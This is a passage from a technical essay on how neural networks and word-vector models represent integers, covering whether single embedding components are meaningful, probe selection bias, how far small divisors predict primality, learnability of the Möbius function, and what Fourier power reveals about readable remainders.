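The first new component is −2.12 for both 14 and 15, so it doesn't distinguish them. The best cut-off on either new axis is 0, which classifies an integer correctly unless noise of the opposite sign outweighs the ±1. For normally distributed noise, the probability of a correct classification is Φ(1/3), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The best single-axis accuracy therefore falls from 100% to about 63%. A probe on both components still scores 100%, because their sum is positive for even integers and negative for odd ones.

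The loss is usually larger with more dimensions. Suppose one of 200 components encodes evenness as ±1 and the other 199 are noise with a standard deviation of 1. After a random rotation, the best of the 200 new axes would typically score only about 58%, because the rotation keeps all the evenness information but spreads it thinly across the axes.

The LSTM's single-component score may therefore be low because the network uses many separate signals that each carry some information about evenness, or because it has one clean evenness direction that does not lie along an axis. The scores of 0.69 and 0.93 are compatible with both explanations.

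### When the axes are not arbitrary

Single components do have a special status in LSA, which uses a truncated singular value decomposition. This finds the strongest pattern in the table of counts, then the strongest one at right angles to it, and so on. Unless two patterns are equally strong, the data determine each component except for its sign, and rotating the axes would mix the patterns. The accuracy of 0.80 therefore means that one of the 65 strongest patterns in the OEIS counts separates even from odd integers fairly well. This is a more definite finding than a good score on an arbitrary axis, although a pattern can be strong without corresponding to any one property.

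Training can also favour particular axes. Many models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each component separately. On its first step, Adam moves every component with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, so for the gradient (3, 1) it moves along (1, 1). If the starting vectors and weights are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1), although the rotated version of the original step would point along (0, 1). Dropout, which sets randomly chosen components to zero during training, favours axes for a similar reason. Plain gradient descent does not favour any axes, because rotating the starting vectors and weights rotates every later step with them.

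Ryskina and Knight probably trained their LSTM with plain gradient descent. Their learning rate of 20 would be extremely high for Adam, but it matches a PyTorch language-model example that uses plain gradient descent, according to the forum thread *What is the word_language_model example's Optimizer?*. If so, the update rule gave component 156 no special status. Dropout could still have given it one. So could reusing the embedding table to score the LSTM's predictions, because an LSTM's output has its own fixed axes.

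Those fixed axes come from a nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to each number separately. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating that output by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change. The two results differ, so a rotation before ReLU can't be undone by rotating back afterwards.

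In research on language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the middle layer of an MLP, a small network inside each transformer block. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and measures a neuron's activation after the nonlinearity. Such a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running representation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Component 156 is a number stored in a table and has no nonlinearity of its own, so calling it a neuron is somewhat misleading.

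The distinction matters because several studies from 2026 found MLP neurons surprisingly easy to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's concepts need not line up with its neurons. They still found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into simpler parts.

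In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

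*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or less of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

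How few neurons a model needs is less settled. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, although the largest needed about twenty times as many in total.

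None of these results applies directly to embedding tables, because they concern units whose axes the nonlinearity fixes. A model could have interpretable MLP neurons while its embedding components remained arbitrary mixtures.

### Choosing the best of many components

Searching 200 components for an evenness neuron gives 200 chances to find one by luck. A component with random signs, unrelated to evenness, has a 22/1,024 chance (about 2%) of matching evenness on at least nine of the first ten integers, if either sign can stand for "even". Among 200 such components, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will match this well. The ten values in the table above are therefore almost no evidence by themselves.

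The longer pattern is much better evidence. If "a few exceptions" up to 50 means at most five, the chance that any of 200 random components would do as well is below one in a million. So component 156 carries information about evenness for small integers, even if its axis is arbitrary.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes can also give plausible results on networks with random weights.

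The bias shrinks as more integers are used for scoring. The best of 200 useless components will typically reach about 71% when chosen and scored on the same 50 integers, but only 55% with 1,000. Ryskina and Knight avoided the bias by choosing on 1 to 1000 and testing on 1001 to 2000, so luck in the search can't explain the scores of 0.69 and 0.80.

Searching for combinations of components increases the risk. In their patent, Knight and Ryskina describe trying different subsets of components, such as 1, 2, 5 or 10 at a time, and keeping the probe that performs best. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose 5 components out of 200. The patent sets some integers aside for testing, but if scores on those integers also decide which probe to keep, an unbiased estimate needs another set that wasn't used to choose the probe.

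Testing on new integers doesn't show that the axis itself is special. To check that, one can randomly rotate the vectors many times, each time choosing the best axis on 1 to 1000 and scoring it on 1001 to 2000. If the original 0.69 is well above nearly all the rotated scores, training has probably aligned evenness with an axis. If 0.69 is typical of those scores, the "neuron" is one of many directions that overlap with evenness. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of MLP neurons.

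Ablation tests instead whether the model needs the component. One could set component 156 to zero for every integer, or to its average value, and measure how much worse the LSTM becomes at predicting the next term of a sequence. Predictions should worsen most where evenness matters, for example in sequences that alternate between even and odd. Doing the same to other components would show whether 156 is unusual. Even if the effect were small, the LSTM might still use evenness, since the other components contain a good deal of information about it.

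### Vectors whose dimensions have known meanings

Such tests are easier to interpret when one already knows what each component represents. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, built vectors of this kind by formula, with no training. For each prime p and each whole number d from 0 to 5, the integer a gets the pair

(cos(2πa/pᵈ⁺¹), sin(2πa/pᵈ⁺¹))

This is the remainder circle described earlier, repeated for periods p, p² and so on up to p⁶. For p = 5, the integer 17 is at 144 degrees on the first circle, or (−0.81, 0.59), and at 244.8 degrees on the circle with period 25. Hwang and colleagues used the 16 primes from 3 to 59, which makes 16 × 6 × 2 = 192 components.

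They left out 2 because sin(2πa/2) is 0 for every integer. The matching cosine is 1 for even integers and −1 for odd ones, so it would have been a perfect evenness neuron. For other primes, the cosine alone does not determine the remainder. For 5, the cosine is −0.81 for both remainders 2 and 3, so the sine is needed to distinguish them. Even in vectors designed to be readable, a single component may not be the right unit to examine.

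Adding 1 to a turns each pair by its own angle. Hwang and colleagues proved that a linear map that respects all these turns can't mix pairs with different periods. If a matrix M carried information from a pair that turns by θ to one that turns by φ, it would have to satisfy

M R(θ) = R(φ) M

where R(θ) is a rotation by θ. All the angles here are different and lie between 0 and 180 degrees, so the only solution is M = 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network will keep the primes apart, because a network need not respect the turns. Hwang and colleagues leave open why training should lead to such a solution.

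Hwang and colleagues tested this with small networks that compute (a + b) mod p. The input has one block per prime, containing the 24 sines and cosines for a and b. The network processes each block separately, then combines the results. After training, they set one block at a time to zero and measured accuracy again without retraining. They used between 4 and 16 primes, with inputs below limits that ranged from 100 to 4,000.

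As a control, they repeated the experiment with the same sines and cosines randomly rearranged, so that a block no longer belonged to one prime. The table shows the drop in accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1.

| Blocks | Fall after zeroing the block for p | Average fall after zeroing another block |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 0.54 to 0.93 | near 0 in most tests with up to 8 primes; 0.03 to 0.09 with 10 or more |
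| Shuffled | 0.10 to 0.55 | 0.14 to 0.46 |

The largest falls in accuracy are about as large as they could be. A network with no information about remainders for p can still guess correctly once in p attempts, so the accuracy of a network that was always right would fall by 1 − 1/p. This averages 0.93 over the 16 primes.

The small effect of the other blocks is surprising because those blocks also contain the missing information. The slowest circle for 5 has a period of 5⁶ = 15,625, so every input below 4,000 has its own point on it. In principle, a network could identify a and b from that circle and work out their remainders modulo 7. The ablations show that the trained networks mostly don't do this and instead rely on the block where the remainder is easy to read.

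Shuffling the components is a simple case of changing the axes. It removes no information from the vector, but it spreads the information about p over many blocks, so zeroing almost any block removes some of it. For the same reason, ablating one block of a learned embedding could fail to isolate a property even if the embedding represented that property perfectly.

Hwang and colleagues then trained networks on products of different primes. For instance, (13 + 15) mod 21 can be worked out from the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and 7, which are 1 and 0 and together give 7. Accuracy was perfect whenever the input limit was at least 500. Zeroing a block for one of the factors lowered accuracy by 0.29 to 0.88, while zeroing the other blocks had no detectable effect in 77% of the set-ups. Hwang and colleagues ran each set-up with only one random seed, so the results show how consistent the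 pattern is across tasks but not how much it varies between training runs.

The choice of primes matters for this clean separation. Nakasho's IntSeqBERT also receives a sine and a cosine for each remainder, but it uses every divisor from 2 to 101. Thirty-three of these divisors are multiples of 3, and the remainder for any of them determines the remainder for 3. Zeroing the pair for 3 would therefore leave 32 other pairs from which the network could recover the same information.

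## How far small divisors alone predict primality

A primality probe could get most of its answers right by detecting divisibility by only a few of the fourteen primes needed to determine primality between 1001 and 2000. Of the 865 composite integers in this range, 732 are multiples of 2, 3 or 5. One can therefore calculate the accuracy that detecting only some of the divisors would give, and compare real scores with it.

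### What each divisor adds

Suppose a probe detects divisibility by every prime up to some limit and labels n prime when none of them divides n. It labels every prime between 1001 and 2000 correctly. Its only errors are composites with no prime factor up to the limit, such as 1007 = 19 × 53 when the limit is 17. The table also gives the precision, the share of integers labelled prime that are prime.

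| Divisors detected | Composites labelled prime | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (always "composite") | 0 | 0.865 | undefined |
| 2 | 365 | 0.635 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 199 | 0.801 | 0.40 |
| up to 5 | 133 | 0.867 | 0.50 |
| up to 7 | 95 | 0.905 | 0.59 |
| up to 11 | 74 | 0.926 | 0.65 |
| up to 13 | 59 | 0.941 | 0.70 |
| up to 17 | 45 | 0.955 | 0.75 |
| up to 19 | 33 | 0.967 | 0.80 |
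| up to 23 | 24 | 0.976 | 0.85 |
| up to 29 | 16 | 0.984 | 0.89 |
| up to 31 | 9 | 0.991 | 0.94 |
| up to 37 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| up to 41 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| up to 43 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The small-divisor rule has to test divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 before it is more accurate than always answering "composite", and even then it classifies only two more integers in every 1,000 correctly. The two methods differ much more in Cohen's kappa, which is about 0.6 for the rule and 0 for the constant answer.

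A fitted probe can depart from the rule when the rule does badly. If the probe can detect only divisibility by 2 and 3, "composite" is still the better guess for every integer, so it could score no higher than the 0.865 baseline even on vectors that encode both divisors perfectly. A primality score at the baseline therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack information about divisors.

The same calculation applies to language models with one token for each integer from 0 to 999. Suppose a probe can detect only divisibility by 2 and 5, which the last digit reveals. Of the 400 integers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 166 are prime, so labelling all of them prime gives 234 false positives and misses the primes 2 and 5. The accuracy is 0.764, well below the baseline of 0.832. If the probe could also detect divisibility by 3, the accuracy would rise to 0.896.

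### Equal scores from different methods

The OEIS-trained LSTM vectors scored 0.95 on primality, between the values in the rows for 13 and 17, but that doesn't mean they encode the divisors up to 13. The frequency test based on Gauvrit and colleagues' line uses no arithmetic, yet it would make about as many mistakes as the divisor rule with limit 17. Neither would miss any primes, so their accuracy, precision and recall (the share of primes found) would be nearly the same.

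However, the divisor rule fails only on composites whose smallest prime factor is 19 or more, whereas the frequency test would also fail on some even numbers, such as 1728. Grouping composites by smallest prime factor and counting how many in each group the probe labels prime would distinguish the two. If the probe relies on divisors, its error rate should be near zero for smallest factors up to some prime and nearly 100% for larger ones.

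Precision and recall are still worth reporting because they distinguish missed primes from composites labelled as prime. An accuracy of 0.865 can come from missing all 135 primes or from finding every prime and mislabelling 135 composites, and these failures need different explanations.

### Adding up the divisors

A linear probe can combine divisors into primality by itself. Let d_p(n) be 1 if p divides n and 0 otherwise, and suppose the vectors contain these yes-or-no features for the fourteen primes up to 43. The probe can then compute

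score(n) = 1/2 − d₂(n) − d₃(n) − d₅(n) − … − d₄₃(n)

For the prime 1009, every feature is 0 and the score is 1/2. For 1003 = 17 × 59, one feature is 1 and the score is −1/2. For 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, three features are 1 and the score is −5/2. The score is positive for every prime in the test range and negative for every composite, so a linear threshold on the divisibility features separates the two. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would make the probe's probabilities at least 0.993 for primes and at most 0.007 for composites. A probe can therefore classify primality perfectly even if the model doesn't store primality itself.

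This depends on having a clean feature for each prime. If the vectors hold remainders on circles instead, the probe has to build each feature from cosines:

d_p(n) = (1/p) · Σ cos(2πkn/p), summed over k = 0, 1, …, p − 1

If p divides n, every cosine is 1 and the sum is p. Otherwise, the angles 2πkn/p are spaced evenly around the circle and their cosines add up to 0. For p = 5 and n = 1, the cosines are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The terms for k and p − k are equal, so 2 and 3 each need one cosine besides the constant, 5 needs two, 7 needs three and 43 needs twenty-one. Building all fourteen features this way takes 134 cosines.

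One circle is enough to detect a single divisor. For example, cos(2πn/7) is 1 for multiples of 7 and at most 0.62 for other integers, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates them. The difficulty arises because a primality probe has only one cut-off for all the divisors together. The smallest case that fails is to detect whether n is divisible by 5 or 7, using one circle for each:

| n | cos(2πn/5) | cos(2πn/7) | Divisible by 5 or 7 |
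|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.81 | 1.00 | yes |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.90 | yes |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | no |
| 9 | 0.31 | −0.22 | no |

The segment from 7 to 10 crosses the segment from 1 to 9 at about (0.31, −0.17), so no straight line can have 7 and 10 on one side and 1 and 9 on the other. Including the sines doesn't help, because n and 35 − n have the same cosines and opposite sines. Averaging 7 with 28, 10 with 25, 1 with 34 and 9 with 26 therefore cancels the sines and leaves the same four points.

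Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, fitted linear regressions to predict the remainder itself from sines and cosines with the right periods. For remainders on division by 3, one sine and one cosine were enough. For 7 they used three pairs, with angles 2πn/7, 4πn/7 and 6πn/7. After fitting on 150 integers drawn from the range up to 2³² − 1, both regressions were right on all 50 test integers. When they removed the cosine from the regression for 3, accuracy fell to 32%, no better than guessing. The experiment shows how easily a linear method can use such features, but because Wu and colleagues chose the periods themselves, it doesn't show whether training would produce them.

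### Nine composites unlike any in the fit

Every composite up to 1000 has a prime factor of at most 31, because the smallest composite without one is 37² = 1369. Nine composites in the test range have no prime factor that small: 1369, 1517, 1591, 1681, 1739, 1763, 1849, 1927 and 1961. The table groups the composites in both ranges by their least prime factor.

| Least prime factor | Composites from 1 to 1000 | Composites from 1001 to 2000 |
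|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499 | 500 |
| 3 | 166 | 166 |
| 5 | 66 | 66 |
| 7 | 37 | 38 |
| 11 or 13 | 36 | 36 |
| 17 to 31 | 27 | 50 |
| 37 to 43 | 0 | 9 |

Even if the vectors contain a perfect feature for divisibility by 37, the integers from 1 to 1000 provide little training signal for a probe to use it correctly. The composite multiples of 37 in that range, such as 74 and 111, all have a smaller prime factor that already marks them as composite. The only integer for which 37 is the sole active feature is 37 itself, which is prime. Once the other weights are large enough, fitting therefore tends to make the weight for 37 positive, which raises the probability the probe assigns to 1369 (37²) being prime. A penalty on large weights could reverse this by keeping the other weights small. The probe would then still assign 74 and 111 a small probability of being prime, and a negative weight for 37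 would reduce the loss.

A probe that relies only on divisors it could learn from the fit should thus reach about 0.991 and misclassify these nine integers. The OEIS FastText probes made at most about five mistakes, so they must have classified at least four of the nine correctly. Divisibility by 37, 41 and 43 is an unlikely explanation. Leakage from the OEIS sequences is more likely, since three of the nine (1369, 1681 and 1849) are squares, which OEIS lists together in many places. The other six are products of two different primes and could also resemble smaller integers of the same kind. Ryskina and Knight do not list individual mistakes, so we can't tell which of the nine the probes got right.

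### Networks trained to recognise primes

Researchers have also trained networks directly on number-theoretic labels, without first learning vectors for some other purpose. The results depend largely on how the integers are written. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise even numbers. Its accuracy was about 50% when the input was the integer as a single quantity, 86% when it was the decimal digits, and 100% when it was the binary digits. In the decimal case, the network received the last digit as a quantity from 0 to 9, and even and odd numbers alternate over that range.

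Digits in base three gave 100% accuracy for remainders on division by 3. The pretrained language model BERT stayed at about 33% with decimal digits but reached 100% when Wu and colleagues added the sum of the digits to the input. Breccia, Gerace and colleagues observe in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025) that high accuracy on primes and related functions has often depended on inputs that contain remainders or sparse encodings.

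In *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a prime classifier on the integers up to a million and tested it on the next two million. It found 99.94% of the primes, but its overall accuracy was only 80.55%, lower than the 93.1% it would have achieved by always answering "composite".

The input encoding accounts for nearly all of this. Lee and Kim represented each integer n by a single 1 in a 150 × 150 × 150 grid, and one of its three coordinates is n mod 150. Since 150 = 2 × 3 × 5², that coordinate alone determines whether 2, 3 or 5 divides n. The table compares the network with the rule that labels n prime when it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

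| | Network | Rule for 2, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of composites recognised | 0.790 | 0.788 |
| Precision for primes | 0.270 | 0.259 |
| Accuracy | 0.806 | 0.802 |

Lee and Kim argue that the network does not imitate the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out the multiples of each smaller prime. Their evidence is that performance barely changed when they removed the integers below 10,000 from training, or trained only on integers up to 100,000. But both training sets still contain many multiples of 2, 3 and 5, which make up 73% of any long stretch of integers. A network that had learned only those three divisors would do equally well in both tests.

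The network's mistakes fit the same explanation. It misclassified as prime 71% of composites with two prime factors, 30% of those with three, 8% of those with four and 1.5% of those with five. The more prime factors an integer has, the more likely one of them is 2, 3 or 5. Lee and Kim sorted the mistakes by number of prime factors, which gives only indirect evidence for this explanation. Sorting them by least prime factor would show whether nearly all the misclassified composites have no prime factor below 7.

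A more pessimistic line of work argues from information theory that primes are unlearnable. Kolpakov and Rocke made this argument in *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) and again in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024). In the 2024 paper, they write the integers as a string with 1 for each prime and 0 for each other integer. They calculate that almost no program much shorter than the string could produce it, so a model would have nothing to learn. However, a short program that tries all possible divisors can print the string to any length. Kolpakov and Rocke acknowledge that such programs exist and that their assumption of independent primes doesn't fully hold.

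Kolpakov and Rocke also trained boosted decision trees on the binary digits of all integers below 2²⁴ and reported a "true positive rate" of 2.2%. That figure is the number of primes the model labelled prime, as a share of all the integers. Since only 6.4% of the integers are prime, the model found about 35% of the primes. It also labelled 32% of the composites prime, so it barely distinguished the two. Labelling every integer whose last binary digit is 1 as prime would find every prime except 2 and mislabel 47% of the composites. The trees received that digit as an input, so their poor result probably reflects how they were trained more than any limit on what can be learned about primes.

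In *Neural Prime Sieves*, Kakkar (2026) repeats the 2.2% figure and then takes up the easier problem of predicting whether a known prime p belongs to families such as the twin primes, which differ from another prime by 2. The network receives p's remainders for small divisors, the gap to the previous prime, and p's approximate size. Small divisors help here too. For example, if p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, then p + 2 is a multiple of 3 and can't be prime.

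Kakkar trained a network on primes up to 10⁹ to distinguish twin primes from isolated primes, those without a twin. From primes near 5 × 10⁸ to primes near 10¹⁶, its recall rose from 81% to 98% for isolated primes but fell from 94% to 53% for twin primes. This suggests that the network may simply have shifted towards the label "isolated" as the primes grew. Kakkar concludes instead that it separates the classes better at larger scales, since recall does not depend on how common a class is, but recall does depend on how readily the network gives that label.

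### Predicting the Möbius function without computing it

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, worked out in detail how a network can predict the Möbius function, μ(n), better than chance without computing it. μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise n is called squarefree, and μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(12) = 0, μ(15) = 1 and μ(7) = −1. A simpler target, μ²(n), is 1 for squarefree integers and 0 for the rest.

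A network that receives n in ordinary digits can learn to spot multiples of 4, 9 and 25, which alone would give about 96.7% accuracy on μ². To rule out this shortcut, Lowry-Duda instead gave the network the remainders of n on division by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. These determine n, but none of them directly shows whether 4 or 9 divides it. Lowry-Duda trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on 1.8 million random integers up to 10¹³.

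It reached 70.64% on μ², against a baseline of 60.79%, and 50.98% on μ, against about 39.2%. One possible explanation was that the network had learned to reconstruct n from its remainders, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem allows. Further experiments spoke against this:

- Networks could not output n from its first ten remainders, or tell whether n was in the lower half of the range.
- They did no better than chance at finding n mod 3 from the remainders for the other 99 primes.
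- They did no better than chance on μ² when the inputs were remainders for the second hundred primes, which also determine n.

Then Lowry-Duda kept only the remainders for 2 and 3, and accuracy on μ² was still 70.1%. The reason is simple. No odd number is a multiple of 4, but half of all even numbers are, so 81% of odd numbers are squarefree and only 41% of even ones. Guessing "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. Lowry-Duda's formula for these probabilities also shows what the remainder for 3 contributes:

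| Share that is squarefree | Not divisible by 3 | Divisible by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 91% | 61% |
| Even | 46% | 30% |

Both odd groups are above 50% and both even groups are below it, so knowing whether 3 divides an integer makes the probabilities more precise but never changes the best guess. Lowry-Duda calculated that using the first 25 primes raises the accuracy only to 70.34%. The network scored 70.64% on 20,000 test integers, so the difference is within sampling error.

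However, the network did not simply label odd numbers squarefree. Its counts of correct answers imply that it labelled about 12,650 of the 20,000 integers squarefree, but only about 10,000 are odd. Even numbers without other small factors are squarefree almost half the time, so labelling them either way has little effect on accuracy, and here too very different sets of answers can have nearly the same score.

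For μ itself, the network succeeded only by recognising integers that are not squarefree. When Lowry-Duda trained only on squarefree integers, the network could not distinguish μ = 1 from μ = −1. Lowry-Duda says such results confuse mathematicians, who tend to look for an algorithm that computes the function, while the network only has to predict it. Charton's transformers for greatest common divisors similarly relied on divisors recognisable from the written digits.

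### A theorem about the sign

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proved that the failure on 1 and −1 is unavoidable for certain networks and training methods. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and width that start from normally distributed weights. Their input is either the remainders of n for d different primes or the d digits of n in a fixed prime base, with each remainder or digit placed on a circle. Training uses gradient descent with random noise and a cap on the size of each gradient. The number of steps, the cap and the precision of the gradients can grow no faster than a fixed power of d.

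Under these conditions, the trained network is unlikely to do noticeably better than always answering 0. For remainders, Pozdnyakov proved that, for any fixed c and A, the probability that the network's squared error is lower by at least d⁻ᶜ falls below d⁻ᴬ once d is large enough. The bound for digits is stronger and falls faster than any power of d.

The proof uses the same rotational freedom that makes single embedding components arbitrary. Rotating the remainder circles is equivalent to replacing n with n + s for some shift s, wrapping round at the end of the range. The network's random starting weights have no preferred direction, so it learns μ(n + s) exactly as well as μ(n) for every s. If these shifted functions have little in common, no single function matches many of them, and the gradient contains so little information about which one is the target that noise obscures it.

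To show that the Möbius function μ has little in common with remainders, we need to bound the sum of μ(n) times a wave of any fixed frequency, over all n below X. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that the size of this sum is less than X divided by any fixed power of log X, once X is large enough, so μ has almost no correlation with any periodic pattern. The theorem does not extend to primality, which correlates strongly with the wave that alternates between even and odd numbers, because every prime except 2 is odd.

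A stronger version of the bound, which limits the sum to roughly X^(3/4), depended on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the hypothesis for the relevant functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the complete proof passed four computer checks without errors.

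Pozdnyakov's theorem is consistent with Lowry-Duda's experiment but doesn't strictly cover it. Lowry-Duda used a transformer and drew integers only up to 10¹³, whereas for 100 primes the theorem's range extends to about 10²¹⁹. The theorem also describes what happens as d grows and gives no accuracy limit for a particular network. It doesn't rule out a network that computes μ, since one could be built to factor n by trial division, but such a network is hard to find by training.

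The theorem also assumes that the encoding of the integers is fixed in advance. It does not cover a transformer with a learned embedding table, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Pozdnyakov expects such a model to fail on μ as well, but nobody has proved this.

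## Periodic patterns that a linear probe cannot read

When integers n are divided by a fixed number, the remainders repeat as n grows, so researchers often look for them by checking whether a model's integer vectors repeat too. Language models' vectors show strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10, which some researchers have taken as evidence that the models learn something about the structure of numbers. Fu and colleagues found the same patterns in every language model and set of word vectors they examined, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in text. They proved that such a pattern can be strong even when a linear probe cannot read the remainder, then trained models under controlled conditions to find out what makes the remainder readable.

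### What Fourier power measures

To look for periods, one reads the vectors in order, e(0), e(1), ..., e(N − 1), and computes their discrete Fourier transform:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

The frequency ν is the number of cycles per integer, so the exponential goes once round a circle every 1/ν integers. For example, ν = 1/10 corresponds to a period of 10. Parts of the vectors that repeat at this frequency add up, and most others cancel. The squared length |F(ν)|² is the power at ν.

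A pattern with period T can also have power at the multiples 2/T, 3/T and so on, which are its harmonics. The total is

P_T = |F(1/T)|² + |F(2/T)|² + … + |F((T − 1)/T)|²

When N is a multiple of T, this total has a simple meaning. Let μ_r be the average vector of the integers with remainder r, and μ the average of all the vectors. Then

P_T = N · (1/T) · Σ |μ_r − μ|², summed over r = 0, 1, …, T − 1

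The total power is N times the variance between the residue-class means. At each of these frequencies, the exponential has the same value for all integers with the same remainder, so the transform depends only on the class means. Turning the T means into T Fourier coefficients works like a rotation, which preserves total squared length.

As a small check, suppose the integers 0 to 3 have the one-component vectors 1, 3, 2 and 6. For T = 2 the exponential alternates between 1 and −1, so F(1/2) = (1 − 3 + 2 − 6)/2 = −3 and the power is 9. The vectors of the even integers average 1.5, those of the odd integers average 4.5, and all four average 3. The variance between the two means is therefore 1.5² = 2.25, and 4 × 2.25 is also 9.

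The power measures how far apart the class means are, but a probe has to classify individual integers, which may lie far from their class mean. The means may also separate only some of the classes. The frequency 5/10 is the same as 1/2, so power at period 2 also counts towards P₁₀. Vectors that record only whether n is even can have a large P₁₀, but a probe on them could predict n mod 10 with at most 20% accuracy, a kappa of 11%.

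### The same power with and without a readable remainder

Fu and colleagues prove their main result with vectors that have a single component:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With T = 10, the formula multiplies the last digit by A and the rest of the number by B, so 347 becomes 7A + 34B. Take A = 5 and the integers 0 to 999. The second term has the same average for every last digit, so B has no effect on the distances between the class means. Whatever B is, the total power is

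P₁₀ = N · A² · (T² − 1)/12 = 1000 × 25 × 99/12 = 206,250

With B = 0.03, the second term is at most 2.97. Integers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those that end in 8 start at 40. A linear probe can put its cuts in the gaps and classify every integer correctly.

With B = 50, 347 becomes 35 + 1,700 = 1,735, which is 5 × 347. Every e(n) is exactly 5n, so the vectors encode only size, and the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear probe with ten outputs can divide a line into at most ten stretches, and it predicts a single digit in each. Within a stretch, it is correct for about one integer in ten, plus at most a small extra at the ends. It can therefore classify at most 109 of the 1,000 integers correctly, barely above chance. The same argument works for any B above 45, because each block of ten integers then ends before the next begins.

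The general theorem is that for any T, any level of power and any margin, there are vectors with power above that level on which no linear classifier's accuracy exceeds 1/T by more than that margin.

However, B = 50 gives power at period 10 but no peak there. A straight line has power at every frequency, falling smoothly from low to high, so period 10 doesn't stand out. Smaller values of B make a better example. Integers with the same last digit lie B apart, which limits the probe to 109 + 45/B correct answers. The power at period 10 is about (50/B)² times the power at neighbouring frequencies.

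| B | Total power P₁₀ | Power at period 10, relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 206,250 | 2.8 million | 100% |
| 1 | 206,250 | 2,500 | at most 15.4% |
| 10 | 206,250 | 25 | at most 11.3% |
| 50 | 206,250 | 1 (no peak) | at most 10.9% |

With B = 10, the peak is 25 times as high as its surroundings and the last digit is still almost unreadable.

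Both terms must lie on the same axis, as they do in the proof. If A and B were vectors on independent axes, as the summary on Fu and colleagues' website describes them, a probe could ignore the B axis and read the last digit perfectly.

### Scatter within the classes

The spread of integers around their own class mean is the within-class scatter. Fisher's ratio, a standard measure of how well a weighted sum separates classes, compares the two kinds of variance:

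Fisher's ratio = (variance between class means) / (average variance within classes)

In the example above, the variance between the means is always 206.25. The variance within classes is 0.75 for B = 0.03 and about 2.1 million for B = 50, so Fisher's ratio falls from 275 to 0.0001.

The full spectrum determines this ratio when there is one component, because the power at all the other non-zero frequencies adds up to N times the within-class variance. It doesn't determine the ratio when there are many components, because summing the power over them discards the information about direction.

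Suppose each of 400 embedding components is +0.1 for even integers and −0.1 for odd ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 integers, the average spectrum of the components has a clear peak at period 2, with about 11 times the average power at other frequencies. The spectrum is the same whether the components share the same noise or have independent noise, but a linear probe's accuracy differs. If the noise is shared, the components are identical, and the best threshold classifies about 54% of integers correctly. If it is independent, their sum is +40 or −40 plus noise with a standard deviation of 20, and a threshold at 0 classifies about 98% correctly.

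Fu and colleagues put limits on how much the power can reveal. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest within-class variance along any direction. For the best weighted sum,

P_T / (N · (T − 1) · λ_max) ≤ Fisher's ratio ≤ P_T / (N · λ_min)

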